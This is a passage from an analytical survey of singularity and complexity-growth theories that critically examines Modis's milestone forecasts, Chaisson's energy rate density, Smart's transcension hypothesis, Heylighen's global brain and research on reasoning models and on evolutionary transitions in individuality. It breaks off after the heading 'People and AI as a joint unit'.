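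The forecast for the next milestone uses n = 14 in the formula. AI lies 0.29 beyond the centre, and multiplying this by 0.8119 gives 0.235. The two brackets are then 1.79 and 2.27, and their product is 4.06. Dividing the numerator, Mα = 0.150, by 4.06 gives a ΔC of 0.037. The reciprocal of ΔC is a gap of 27 years from 2023, which puts the next milestone in 2050. The same calculation gives further gaps of 35 and 57 years, which put the following milestones in 2085 and 2142. Using all 128 events, Modis gets 2052, 2092 and 2163.

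He suggests that the milestone around 2050 could be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. By his measure, it would add less complexity than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor together. The curve's highest value, Mα/4, corresponds to a gap of 26.6 years, so milestones of this importance should never come closer together than that.

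### How much the fit can show

All 13 data points lie before the centre of the curve. The gaps between them briefly stopped shortening, going from 103 years to 46, 46 and then 28, but the list contains no observed decline.

As with Korotayev's hyperbola, large errors in the early gaps barely lower R-squared, because the first eight milestones together add only 7 percent as much complexity as the Internet. Modis notes that the milestones since the Renaissance largely determine the forecasts. Only five of those milestones have a known gap, and the curve has three adjustable constants.

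A curve with no decline fits about as well. Suppose that the complexity each milestone adds levels off at 0.04, or one milestone every 25 years:

ΔC = 0.04 / (1 + e^(−0.8(n − 11.5)))

This curve fits the dates in the table with an R-squared of 0.97. It predicts the next milestones in about 2051, 2078 and 2104, whereas the bell curve predicts them in 2050, 2085 and 2142. A milestone in 2050 would therefore support both curves, and their predictions would not clearly diverge until the twenty-second century.

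In the 2002 fit, the peak was at about 1990, just before the Internet milestone. In the new fit, it falls between the Internet and AI, or around 2015 if its position between them is converted proportionally to a date. Fits to an unfinished S-curve tend to set the ceiling too low, which makes the peak appear too early. Adding data then moves it later, as happened here.

### Population, and the advice to slow down

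Modis thinks population growth may be a cause. He fitted a logistic curve to world population since 1950 and found that the yearly increase peaked in 1997. When he plotted complexity by calendar year, its curve lagged the population curve by 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn needs to grow up and begin to contribute. He says this does not prove causation. He also notes that the peak of complexity falls within the lifetimes of the baby boomers, whom he defines as people born from 1934 to 1972.

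A delay between two bell curves is weak evidence, because any two bell curves have some delay between their peaks. The mechanism is also doubtful, because Kremer's model ties invention to the number of people, which is still rising. Modis cites Hanson's argument that innovation declines when population declines, but changes it to say that innovation declines when population growth merely slows. He justifies the change by arguing that a growing population raises society's entropy, which again relies on the analogy with physics.

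Modis also finds support for his expectation of declining complexity in a 2011 paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?* He says they studied profound social changes over shorter periods, some driven by technology and some simply by people. He reports none of their data or dates, so the citation doesn't provide a second estimate of when complexity peaks.

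He argues that society should flatten the curve, slowing down to prolong the peak, because people have thrived while complexity was rising and will probably do less well when it falls. He recommends simpler lives and lower consumption, and sees the minimalist and degrowth movements as early signs of such a change. Slowing down would reduce α, and he expects the eventual total M to rise as a result, because he and Alain Debecker found a negative correlation between the two in 1994.

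That study was about the uncertainty of fitted S-curves. When an estimate of the steepness is too low, the estimate of the ceiling tends to be too high, but this doesn't mean that slowing a real process raises its ceiling. And under Modis's own rule, a longer wait for the next milestone would mean that AI had added less complexity.

### Who decides what counts

The equal-importance rule depends on judging which events are important enough, and Modis mostly makes that judgment for recent events. An acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet. If he had added Facebook, dated to its 2004 launch, the gap after the Internet would have been nine years, and the Internet's score would have been 0.11, three times the maximum of his curve. He doubted that people would remember Facebook in a thousand years. This is a fair reason to leave it out, but it applies equally to other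 recent events.

His treatment of AI shows how much room there is for judgement in choosing milestones. In 2022 he wrote that no milestone had appeared since 1995, although the exponential curve implied there should have been five by 2021. He expected one in about 2033 and suggested that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might qualify. By 2025 he had counted AI as a milestone in its own right, ten years ahead of the forecast. He listed it together with social media, which had been in wide use for more than a decade by 2023.

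This grouping matters most if change becomes very fast. Modis combines events that lie close together, as he did with nuclear energy, the transistor and DNA. If AI led to several inventions of that importance within a few years, counting each one separately would break the 26.6-year limit and refute the curve, but counting them all as one milestone, or as part of the one dated 2023, would not.

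## Complexity growth as a cosmic trend

Modis's forecast depends on which events he counts as milestones. Chaisson avoids that choice by measuring energy rate density, the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system per second. This lets him put technology on a curve that starts in the early universe. The systems theorist John Smart uses some of Chaisson's data but draws a much bolder conclusion. He thinks the universe develops somewhat like an embryo, and that intelligence everywhere passes through the same main stages.

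### Energy rate density

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) reasons that every organised system needs a flow of energy to stay organised. Stars collapse when fusion stops, and people die when they stop eating. Total energy would be a poor measure of complexity, because a star uses far more of it than an amoeba, which is more complex. He also considers information and entropy too abstract and too hard to measure across such different systems.

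The calculation is a single division:

energy rate density = power / mass

An adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day takes in about 11.3 million joules. Spread over 86,400 seconds, that is 131 watts, and for a body of 70 kilograms it comes to 1.9 watts per kilogram. Chaisson rounds this to 2. (He works in ergs per second per gram, and 10,000 of those units equal one watt per kilogram.)

At rest, the same body uses only about 82 watts. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass, or 1.4 kilograms, but uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy, which is 12 to 15 watts per kilogram. The Sun is enormously powerful but so massive that it produces only 0.0002 watts per kilogram.

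| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.1 to 1 |
| Animals | 0.3 to 10 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Humanity as a whole | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | 8,200 |

Kinds of systems that appeared more recently generally have higher values, and the same is true of human societies. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) gives the estimates below. The last column comes from a formula that fits them, 2 × (3,000,000/T)^0.28, where T is the number of years ago.

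| Society | Years ago | Chaisson's estimate (watts per kilogram) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines | 3 million | 2 | 2.0 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Farmers | 10,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Industrial societies | 200 | 30 | 29.5 |
| Developed countries | 0 | 200 | no value |

Chaisson describes this growth as exponential, but it accelerates faster than an exponential. The first doubling took 2.7 million years, while the threefold rise from farmers to industrial societies took less than 10,000. The formula is in the same family as Korotayev's hyperbola but is much less steep. It goes to infinity today only because T counts back from today, so it can't serve as a forecast. The close fit is unimpressive because it rests on four rounded estimates. Modis suspects that guesswork in such estimates could hide a levelling-off.

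Total energy use on Earth can't grow indefinitely, because nearly all of it ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 19 terawatts, and the planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Chaisson calculates that adding heat equal to 4 percent of that sunlight, or 4,800 terawatts, would warm the surface by about 3°C. At 2 percent annual growth, energy use doubles every 35 years and would cause this warming after eight doublings, or 280 years, even without any greenhouse gas emissions. The calculation covers fuels and nuclear power but not energy from sunlight that would reach the ground anyway. Individual devices could still become more energy-dense, because the limit applies to total use.

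### Does energy flow measure complexity?

In a comment published with Chaisson's 2012 paper, Modis called energy rate density the best attempt to quantify complexity that he had seen. But he thought nobody would accept that a jet engine is 1,000 times as complex as a mammal, or that riding a bicycle is ten times as complex as playing the violin. Chaisson's figures are 20 watts per kilogram for cycling and 5 for the violin, so the ratio is four. Cutting down trees, at 8, also scores higher than the violin, so these numbers seem to measure physical effort.

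Old engines pose the same difficulty. The single-cylinder Daimler engine of 1899 scores 22, higher than a human brain. The Wright brothers' homemade aircraft engine of 1903 scores about 100, more than three times a modern laptop's score.

Energy rate density also does not account for efficiency. If an engineer redesigned a computer to do the same work with half the power and the same mass, its energy rate density would halve. Chaisson answers that miniaturisation has more than offset such savings. He thinks the rise in energy rate density parallels Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every 18 months, and may even explain it.

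His own data don't support this. ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, scores 6.4, and the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s scores 32, but the laptop scores only 28. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors grows about a millionfold in 30 years, yet over roughly that period energy rate density fell slightly. Most of the progress in computing came from doing more with each joule, which energy rate density doesn't measure.

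The scores also depend on where Chaisson draws the boundary of a system. His 2012 calculation divides humanity's power use, 18 terawatts or about 2,600 watts per person, by the mass of people's bodies. But food accounts for only about 130 of those watts, and most of the rest flows through buildings, vehicles and machines, whose mass he leaves out. If they weighed 100 times as much as people, including them would cut humanity's score from 50 to about 0.5, in the range for plants. He also averages a person's energy use over the whole day but a car's over six hours of driving. Over 24 hours, the car would score about 30.

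Chaisson replies that energy rate density measures complexity, not intelligence, so a machine with a high score need not be smarter than a person. He thinks aircraft deserve their high scores because operating in three dimensions is demanding, and points out that birds score highest among animals. His values are typical ones, with unavoidable outliers, and he cares more about the trend over 14 billion years than about any single number. Other measures may suit one kind of system better, but he knows of none that covers them all. He also doesn't think more energy is always better, because each system has a range below which it cannot sustain itself and above which it breaks down.

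These replies are reasonable for the broad order of stars, living things and technology, where the differences are very large. They work less well within technology. Engines form the top of the curve there, so they can't be treated as outliers, and a high score can come from raw power as easily as from intricate organisation. The measure is therefore least reliable for technology, the part of the curve that matters most for AI.

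### One singularity among many

Chaisson uses "singularity" to mean any major evolutionary milestone, such as the formation of stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms or the birth of language. He believes a technological singularity is near and may threaten people, but he sees nothing in the data to suggest that it is unique. He thinks it will be neither the high point nor the end of cosmic evolution.

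Chaisson's measure of complexity, energy rate density, gives some support to the idea that complexity growth may slow. It rises at least 500-fold from the Sun to plants, but only 54-fold from humanity as a whole to a Boeing 747. The overall curve also appears to consist of many S-curves. Modis took this as a sign that the growth of complexity will soon slow. Chaisson accepts that growth may slow but insists that complexity itself does not fall in systems that survive.

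None of this answers Good's argument about machines that design better machines. The energy curve can't show whether the loop gain in AI research is above 1, or how long each round of improvement would take. An intelligence explosion could be one of many comparable events in cosmic history and still transform human life within a few years.

Chaisson admits that his data can't show whether people will merge with machines, lose control of them or live alongside them. He finds coexistence plausible because earlier transitions often led to it, as with plants and animals. He also argues that, given the long rise in complexity, people neither should nor could halt the growth of machines. The trend may be relevant to whether people could halt this growth, but it isn't a reason to think they shouldn't.

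### Evolutionary and developmental processes

Smart presented his theory in *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), a chapter of Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009). He took the model from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how embryos develop and how that development changes over generations. He distinguishes two kinds of process:

- *Evolutionary processes* create variety. They branch in many directions, and nobody can predict their particular results.
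- *Developmental processes* converge. They pass through the same stages in the same order, so anyone who has seen enough cases can predict the next stage.

Identical twins have different fingerprints and differ in the fine wiring of their brains, but they look alike, mature at about the same rate and tend to have similar lifespans. Smart thinks the universe is similar, in that most of its details are accidents, but physics leads to chemistry, then to life, society and technology. This sequence resembles Turchin and Heylighen's metasystem transitions.

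Under his 95/5 rule, an average of about 95 percent of what it takes to describe how a complex system arises and is controlled concerns unpredictable, bottom-up processes, and only about 5 percent concerns predictable, top-down ones. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, perhaps 2 to 3 percent of some 13,000 genes guide development, and such genes change very little over long periods. If history works the same way, most events are noise, and scholars can easily overlook the few predictable stages.

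Smart calls this a rule of thumb and says he doesn't know why it should hold. A share of genes and a share of historical events have no common unit, so "95 percent" means little more than "most". The rule also makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can blame any failed forecast on the unpredictable 95 percent.

Dated forecasts are a better test, and Smart made one about AI. In 2009 he expected computers to be able to hold sophisticated conversations within about a decade, using language systems built statistically. Today's chatbots match that description, although they came into wide use only in late 2022. The forecast was good, but Smart could have made it by following a trend in language software, without any theory of the universe.

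### Denser and more efficient intelligence

Smart's central claim is that the most advanced systems do more and more with less space, time, energy and matter, and pack more activity into each unit of them. He calls this STEM compression, after the four initials:

- *Space.* The most complex activity has moved from galaxies to planets, then to living things, cities and, soon, computers.
- *Time.* Major steps follow one another faster, and signals in electronics travel up to 10 million times as fast as signals in the brain.
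- *Energy.* Newer systems have higher energy rate densities. They also store information with weaker forces, from nuclear forces to chemical bonds to connections between neurons.
- *Matter.* Cells fold long strands of DNA into a tiny space, and engineers fit ever more transistors onto a chip.

Small systems have a physical advantage. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, notes that the speed of light is less limiting at small scales. Light crosses a one-centimetre chip in about 0.03 nanoseconds but takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a mind spread across the galaxy would think extremely slowly.

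Smart fills a gap in Chaisson's measure by including efficiency. But density and efficiency can move in opposite directions, as when a better chip draws less power for the same mass. Smart has no formula that combines them, so almost any improvement can count as compression. He acknowledges that the idea needs to be much more quantitative.

His energy figures also come from a different choice of system. He uses a table that Chaisson published in 2001, in which a Pentium II processor has a value of 10 million watts per kilogram. He infers from such figures that independent computers could learn about 10 million times as fast as human society. But Chaisson later gave a value of 28 watts per kilogram for a complete laptop, about half that of society. A processor can't work without the rest of the computer, and energy flow also doesn't measure how fast a system learns.

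Like Kurzweil, Smart expects each kind of system to run out of new possibilities and a faster one to take over, as culture took over from biology. New families of marine animals, for example, have appeared at a much lower rate since the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, except after mass extinctions. In Smart's account, faster systems keep replacing slower ones until they reach the limits of physics.

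### The developmental singularity and the transcension hypothesis

At those limits, intelligence would become something like a black hole, an end point Smart calls the developmental singularity. He relies on the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that in a computer as dense as a black hole, a signal could cross the machine in about the time it takes to change one bit. Smart thinks civilisation on Earth might approach the limits of computation within hundreds of years.

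He suggests several reasons why a civilisation would choose this path. Time runs more slowly near a black hole, so the history of the outside universe would seem to pass very quickly. Civilisations in separate black holes could also meet when the black holes merged, and the wait would seem very short to them. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that black holes produce new universes with slightly different physical constants. If so, intelligence might play a part in the reproduction of universes.

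Each of these steps is speculative. Lloyd's theoretical limit doesn't show that anyone could build such a computer or get an answer out of it. The slowing of time helps an observer who hovers just outside a black hole, but one who falls in doesn't see the universe's whole future. The trend toward smaller components would also have to continue far below the size of an atom. Smart notes that 25 powers of ten separate an atom from the Planck length, the scale at which current physics stops working. He treats this range as room for engineering, but nobody knows how to build anything at those scales.

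In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), Smart applied the idea to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of other civilisations. He argues that advanced civilisations don't spread across the galaxy. They move into ever smaller and denser environments and eventually leave the visible universe. This leads to two predictions for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence:

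- *Signals that stop.* A young civilisation leaks radar, radio and television signals into space. The leakage always ends once the civilisation has developed intelligence beyond biology and recognises where it is heading.
- *Missing planets.* Astronomers will find fewer planets with signs of life in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, where the oldest civilisations have already left.

Smart also thinks advanced civilisations may consider it wrong to send one-way messages, because everyone who received them would develop more similarly.

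Under the hypothesis, astronomers would usually hear nothing even if many civilisations arose. Suppose that a million civilisations arise in the Milky Way over five billion years and that each leaks signals for 200 years. At any given time, signals from an average of only 0.04 civilisations would be passing Earth.

Silence is weak evidence for Smart's hypothesis because it would also follow if civilisations were rare, destroyed themselves or switched to communications that don't leak. Self-destruction or a switch in communications would explain a signal that stopped just as well. The missing planets are a more distinctive prediction, although other conditions, such as more frequent stellar explosions, could also make life rarer in the inner galaxy. Old civilisations that had visibly rebuilt whole galaxies would be the clearest evidence against Smart, since he allows only for brief or small-scale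 exceptions.

### One universe and many lineages

Biologists know that embryos follow a developmental path because they have observed many of them. There is only one observable universe, and its life cycle, if it has one, is not over. Nobody can compare it with others to find out which of its stages are typical.

*Development of the universe* (2008), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts written before a conference on Smart's idea, raises a related objection. It argues that saying the universe evolves in the biological sense is a category error. Biological evolution is descent with modification from common ancestors. Life on Earth shows what physics produced in one place, and the universe as a whole need not behave the same way.

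One reader replied that physical laws seem to be the same everywhere. For example, the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's is almost identical in a galaxy six billion light years away. This supports the part of Smart's theory about planets, since similar conditions could lead to similar forms of life, but it doesn't show that universes reproduce.

Smart's main answer is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. *Articles and Books*, a page from the Acceleration Studies Foundation, which he founded, lists it as evidence for his theory. He draws on the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who has documented many cases, including eyes and jointed limbs. Fast swimmers need a streamlined shape because of the physics of water, so Smart expects fast swimmers on other Earth-like planets to have it too. Earth's different lineages thus provide many cases to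 compare, even though there is only one universe to study. Smart adds that biologists can test for convergence by observing fast-growing bacteria over many generations.

Convergent evolution is good evidence that physics limits the forms life can take, but much weaker evidence for the later stages that Smart's argument requires. Eyes have evolved many times, but a civilisation able to build computers has arisen only once on Earth, and all known AI comes from it. Known lineages also share a planet and distant ancestors, so they can't show how often life begins elsewhere or how often it becomes intelligent.

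For the universe itself, Smart relies on an analogy. Small changes to certain physical constants would prevent complex structures from forming, just as changes to the genes that guide development usually harm an embryo. Evo Devo Universe, the research community he co-founded, makes the same comparison. In *Humanity Rising*, Smart (2015) argues that if the universe grows up, reproduces and dies, it must have predictable stages. Convergent evolution on Earth provides no evidence for that premise. In 2009, Smart called the theory a "just so" story, to be treated with caution until someone could evaluate it more objectively.

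### Open path or predictable stages

Chaisson and Smart agree that change is accelerating, that machines may come to exceed people in complexity, and that the two may merge or coexist. They disagree about how much of this anyone can predict. Chaisson holds that chance plays a part in every evolutionary step, so accurate prediction is impossible even in principle. He thinks new forms of complexity will inevitably appear and some may eventually surpass humanity, but that no particular form is inevitable. He also sees no purpose or plan in the process.

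Smart attributes the details to chance but considers the main stages as predictable as a child's growth into an adult. In a 2021 essay, Smart argued that systems become more stable and predictable as they mature, since development fails far less often in adults than in embryos. A reader suggested that this might be survivorship bias, because embryos with serious defects die early. Smart replied that survivors also become more stable as their networks of control mature.

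That may be true of organisms, which biologists can follow from conception to death. But the only known technological civilisation has survived so far, so nobody can tell how many fail before they mature. Smart concedes there is little science to prove or disprove his belief that life beyond biology is inevitable on Earth-like planets.

Because of this disagreement, Chaisson and Smart would interpret a technological stall or human extinction differently. Chaisson counts extinction among humanity's possible futures, and the trend he describes could continue in other systems elsewhere. Smart would have to treat either outcome as a failure of development, which he expects to be rare among civilisations as advanced as ours.

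## The emergence of a higher level of organisation

Smart modelled his predictable stages on the growth of an embryo. Turchin and Heylighen instead start from the origin of multicellular organisms, when cells that had lived alone became parts of a larger whole. They expect people and their machines to go through something similar, and Heylighen interprets the present acceleration as a sign that they are joining together.

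### How cells became organisms

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution. In most of them, units that had reproduced on their own could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes, a bacterium and its host merged into the complex cell, single cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted changes in how life stores and passes on information, so their list ends with language and human societies. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* repeats a common objection to this last entry, that no free-living units merged into a higher-level individual. Biologists call such a merger an evolutionary transition in individuality.

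*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) explains how such a merger could begin among cells that cannot work together. In a hypothetical pond where only the surface has plenty of oxygen, cells that stick to a reed can grow there as a mat. Mats eventually become too heavy and collapse. Cells from a neighbouring mat then settle on the empty reed and start a new mat that resembles the one they came from. Mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so natural selection acts on whole mats as well as on single cells.

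This changes which cells do well. Fast-growing cells win within a mat, but if their mat collapses early, they leave few descendants. Cells that grow more slowly and make glue do better over the long run. Selection between mats can then produce specialists, with some cells holding the mat together and others founding new ones. At first the reeds impose this life cycle, but the cells' own development can later take it over. Once a cell can reproduce only through the group, it also gains less by outgrowing its neighbours. In cancer, shared control fails and a mutated cell keeps dividing despite signals to stop.

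Rainey's colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested selection between groups in the laboratory. They mixed two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed green and the other red, and kept 60 such communities. Every 48 hours they discarded half of them and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mix, both strains survived. Selection between groups can therefore outweigh competition within them, but it needs many groups that die and leave offspring.

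### Turchin's metasystem transition

In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Valentin Turchin described the emergence of a higher level of organisation as a metasystem transition, in which a new system arises that controls several existing ones by choosing among their possible states. In Turchin's series, thinking is the control of mental associations, and culture is the control of thinking. The joining of cells into a body is also a metasystem transition.

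Turchin's concept of a metasystem transition is broader than the biologists' concept because it does not require reproduction. A group of towns that came under one government would have gone through a metasystem transition, even if the resulting state never produced another like itself. Humanity could therefore meet Turchin's condition much more easily. However, not everything in the history of cells applies to his theory, because selection between reproducing groups of cells kept the parts working for the whole.

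### From less friction to a global brain

Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) gives the fullest argument that acceleration leads to such a transition. It begins with competition, in which whoever gets more out of the same effort tends to win, so methods become more efficient. For example, a letter that took a month to arrive by mounted courier conveyed information at about 0.03 bits per second. A telegraph sent about 3, and by 2007 the best fibre-optic links carried billions.

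Heylighen describes this as a loss of friction, which lets the effects of an action travel further. If a story passes through ten people and each preserves 80 percent of it, only 11 percent reaches the end. If each preserves 99 percent, as people nearly do when they forward an email, 90 percent arrives. People therefore affect far more strangers than they used to, and get in one another's way more often. Heylighen calls this interference social friction, and expects societies to reduce it too, through institutions as simple as right-of-way rules at a crossing.

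Nobody has to plan these institutions. An animal that crosses a field flattens the grass, others follow the easier route, and eventually a path forms. Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Ants do it with scent, which grows stronger on trails that lead to food. Google's ranking of web pages works similarly, because every link to a page helps others find it. On Wikipedia the trace is the text itself, which one stranger writes and another corrects. As the traces accumulate, the environment increasingly shapes what its users do.

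Innovation then speeds up, because others can find and improve whatever one person discovers, and some of the improvements make the shared medium itself better. Heylighen takes his mathematics from Korotayev's model of the feedback loop between population and technology. He answers the objection that this loop broke in the 1960s by arguing that as families became smaller, people became healthier and better educated, so each of them could contribute more. Growth in "human potential" would replace growth in numbers, and technology could keep growing hyperbolically after population had stopped doing so. This is possible, but Heylighen concedes that human potential is hard to quantify, and he gives no data showing that it has grown fast enough.

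The final step is the global brain. Connections between neurons grow stronger with successful use, and Heylighen wants links on the web to do the same. People who work on a shared page resemble the parts of a brain that pool their results, and software agents can search the network for them. People and machines would form a system that learns and solves problems as a whole. This brain would direct what Heylighen calls a global superorganism, which would include all of humanity, its technology and most of the surrounding ecosystems.

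For Heylighen, the singularity is the transition to this new organisation. Forecasts fail beyond that point because different rules apply. He collects four estimates of the date, from Vinge, von Foerster, Kurzweil, and Johansen and Sornette, and summarises them as around 2040, give or take a decade or two. He is more cautious than Kurzweil, putting little weight on the number and regarding the trends as mostly qualitative and only partly captured by data. He still expects a momentous change, probably within his own lifetime. The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because von Foerster's came from a curve that population growth had stopped following long before Heylighen wrote, and Vinge's was a judgement about machine intelligence.

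The weakest step in the argument is from efficient technology to good coordination. Ants have useful trails because colonies with poor ones died out, but there is only one internet, so it can't be improved by the same kind of selection. Competition between websites favours whatever attracts users, which may or may not be good for those users. Heylighen acknowledged that the internet of 2007 produced confusion, overload and crime, and blamed this on growth too fast for institutions to keep up. If growth continues to accelerate, the gap could widen. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) also describes society as a superorganism, but takes this danger more seriously. It argues that people's understanding of the world already lags behind the pace of change, and that acting on outdated models makes the system less stable. The instability might push society into a new form of organisation,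 or it might be catastrophic.

### A social intelligence explosion

A newer version of the theory gives a much larger role to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence. It argues that human intelligence is already collective and that every earlier leap in intelligence created a larger thinking group. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run.

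Evans and colleagues argue that AI continues this series because language models learn from the written record of human social life. The next explosion would come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. People and agents would combine in shifting teams called centaurs. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the work and combine the results.

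AI agents would also need social forms of control. Developers currently correct models largely through human feedback. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it wouldn't work for billions of agents. They propose institutions with defined roles, like those of judge and jury in a court, and AI systems that check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

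Their main experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them co-wrote. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another AI system then searched the working for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint or a disagreement.

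At equal length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of viewpoint, than the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The differences between QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart were 46 and 38 points. These behaviours were more common on harder problems.

To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues intervened inside a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and fell to 23.8 percent when they suppressed the pattern.

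In a third set of experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent over 250 training steps, and it began to question and contradict itself without being rewarded for this. They also showed some models examples of dialogue before this training, and others monologues on the same problems. After 40 steps, the Qwen models that had seen dialogues reached 38 percent accuracy, compared with 28 percent for those that had seen monologues. For another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent.

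This is good evidence that arguing back and forth helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that a society is doing the reasoning. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often, and a single careful thinker does both. Kim and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the model's working is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's imitation of a discussion. They also note that their training experiments used small models and simple tasks. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models, but the intervention tested one pattern in one small model on one kind of puzzle.

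Even if a model contained a real society, that would not count against Good's argument. All the voices belong to one network, which a developer trains, copies and replaces as a unit. If that network can design a better one, the cycle of improvement proceeds as Good described.

### Erden's argument from evolution

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) treats machines as part of the long rise of complexity. It defines the singularity as a period in which major breakthroughs follow one another so quickly that they transform human life within a lifetime. This period would continue a trend as old as life, driven by the reuse of working parts. Evolution keeps proven components and recombines them at a higher level, which makes the next level easier to reach. Inventors do the same with existing technology.

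AI would join this process through a cycle in which a system with a better model of the world acts more effectively and can build tools, then uses them to gather knowledge that improves its model again. In Erden's view, the AI of 2025 could not sustain such a cycle, because a neural network that learns a new task tends to overwrite what it knew and has no separate parts to keep and reuse. Erden therefore proposes designs closer to living things, which protect parts that work and grow new ones where needed. A footnote connects this to Turchin by describing the singularity as a series of metasystem transitions at ever shorter intervals, which today's unstructured networks have no mechanism to produce.

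The weakness Erden diagnoses is real, but it doesn't rule out recursive improvement with present methods. Erden notes that networks keep old skills if they train on old and new material together, which developers can do each time they build a successor. Knowledge can also accumulate outside the network, in code, notes and research papers that the next system reads. This is Heylighen's stigmergy, and it requires no change in how a network learns. The warning by Chan and colleagues, for example, did not assume a new paradigm of the kind Erden describes.

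### Is humanity becoming an individual?

Heylighen's superorganism is partly a metaphor, but some biologists have asked whether human society literally meets the criteria for a new individual. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, argues that it does, using three measures taken from earlier transitions: the number of members, their specialisation, and whether they can still survive apart from the whole.

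| Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer band | 25 to 40 | 2 to 4 |
| Uruk, Mesopotamia | 40,000 | More than 10 |
| Ancient Egypt | About 1.6 million | More than 60 |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Largest countries today | More than 1 billion | Thousands |

On the third measure, a few members of a band could leave and, with luck, start an independent group. Carmel thinks this became nearly impossible with the first city-states, because no small group still had all the necessary skills.

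In the biological transitions that Carmel examined, members first specialised into those that reproduced and those that did not, such as queens and workers, in groups of only a few hundred, but human societies have reached a billion members without any such division. Carmel replies that societies may not need this division because they evolve through culture, which spreads between unrelated people. He offers four predictions as a test. As societies grow more complex, they should regulate their members more, meet more of their basic needs, win more of their conflicts with individuals, and protect their population better against the climate. But a state could do all four by becoming richer and better organised, without turning into an organism.

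Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that the missing element is reproduction by the society itself. Natural selection builds new individuals when groups leave offspring groups that resemble them. Beehives do this, but states mostly survive, grow or absorb their neighbours. Rainey compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain, where competition doesn't make a squirrel population an organism.

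Nejad Kourki also reports four reasons for doubt from the biologist Daniel McShea: there is no selection through reproduction, people belong to many overlapping groups, they can change occupation, and they have not become simpler, as the parts of a new individual usually do. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* treats individuality as a matter of degree, but identifies a main threshold, the point at which some members become irreversibly committed to a helper's role. Human occupations do not meet this threshold, because an accountant can still become a farmer and can have children in either job.

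The biological evidence therefore supports growing interdependence but not a new individual. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), which Szathmáry co-wrote, calls the whole field "still largely speculative". A single global superorganism would be an even harder case than a state, because it would have no rivals and so could not be shaped by selection between superorganisms. Turchin's looser condition avoids this objection, as people and machines could still come under a new level of control. But nothing in the theory would then ensure that the controlling system served its members, whereas in living bodies, selection between bodies does much to ensure this.

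### People and AI as a joint unit

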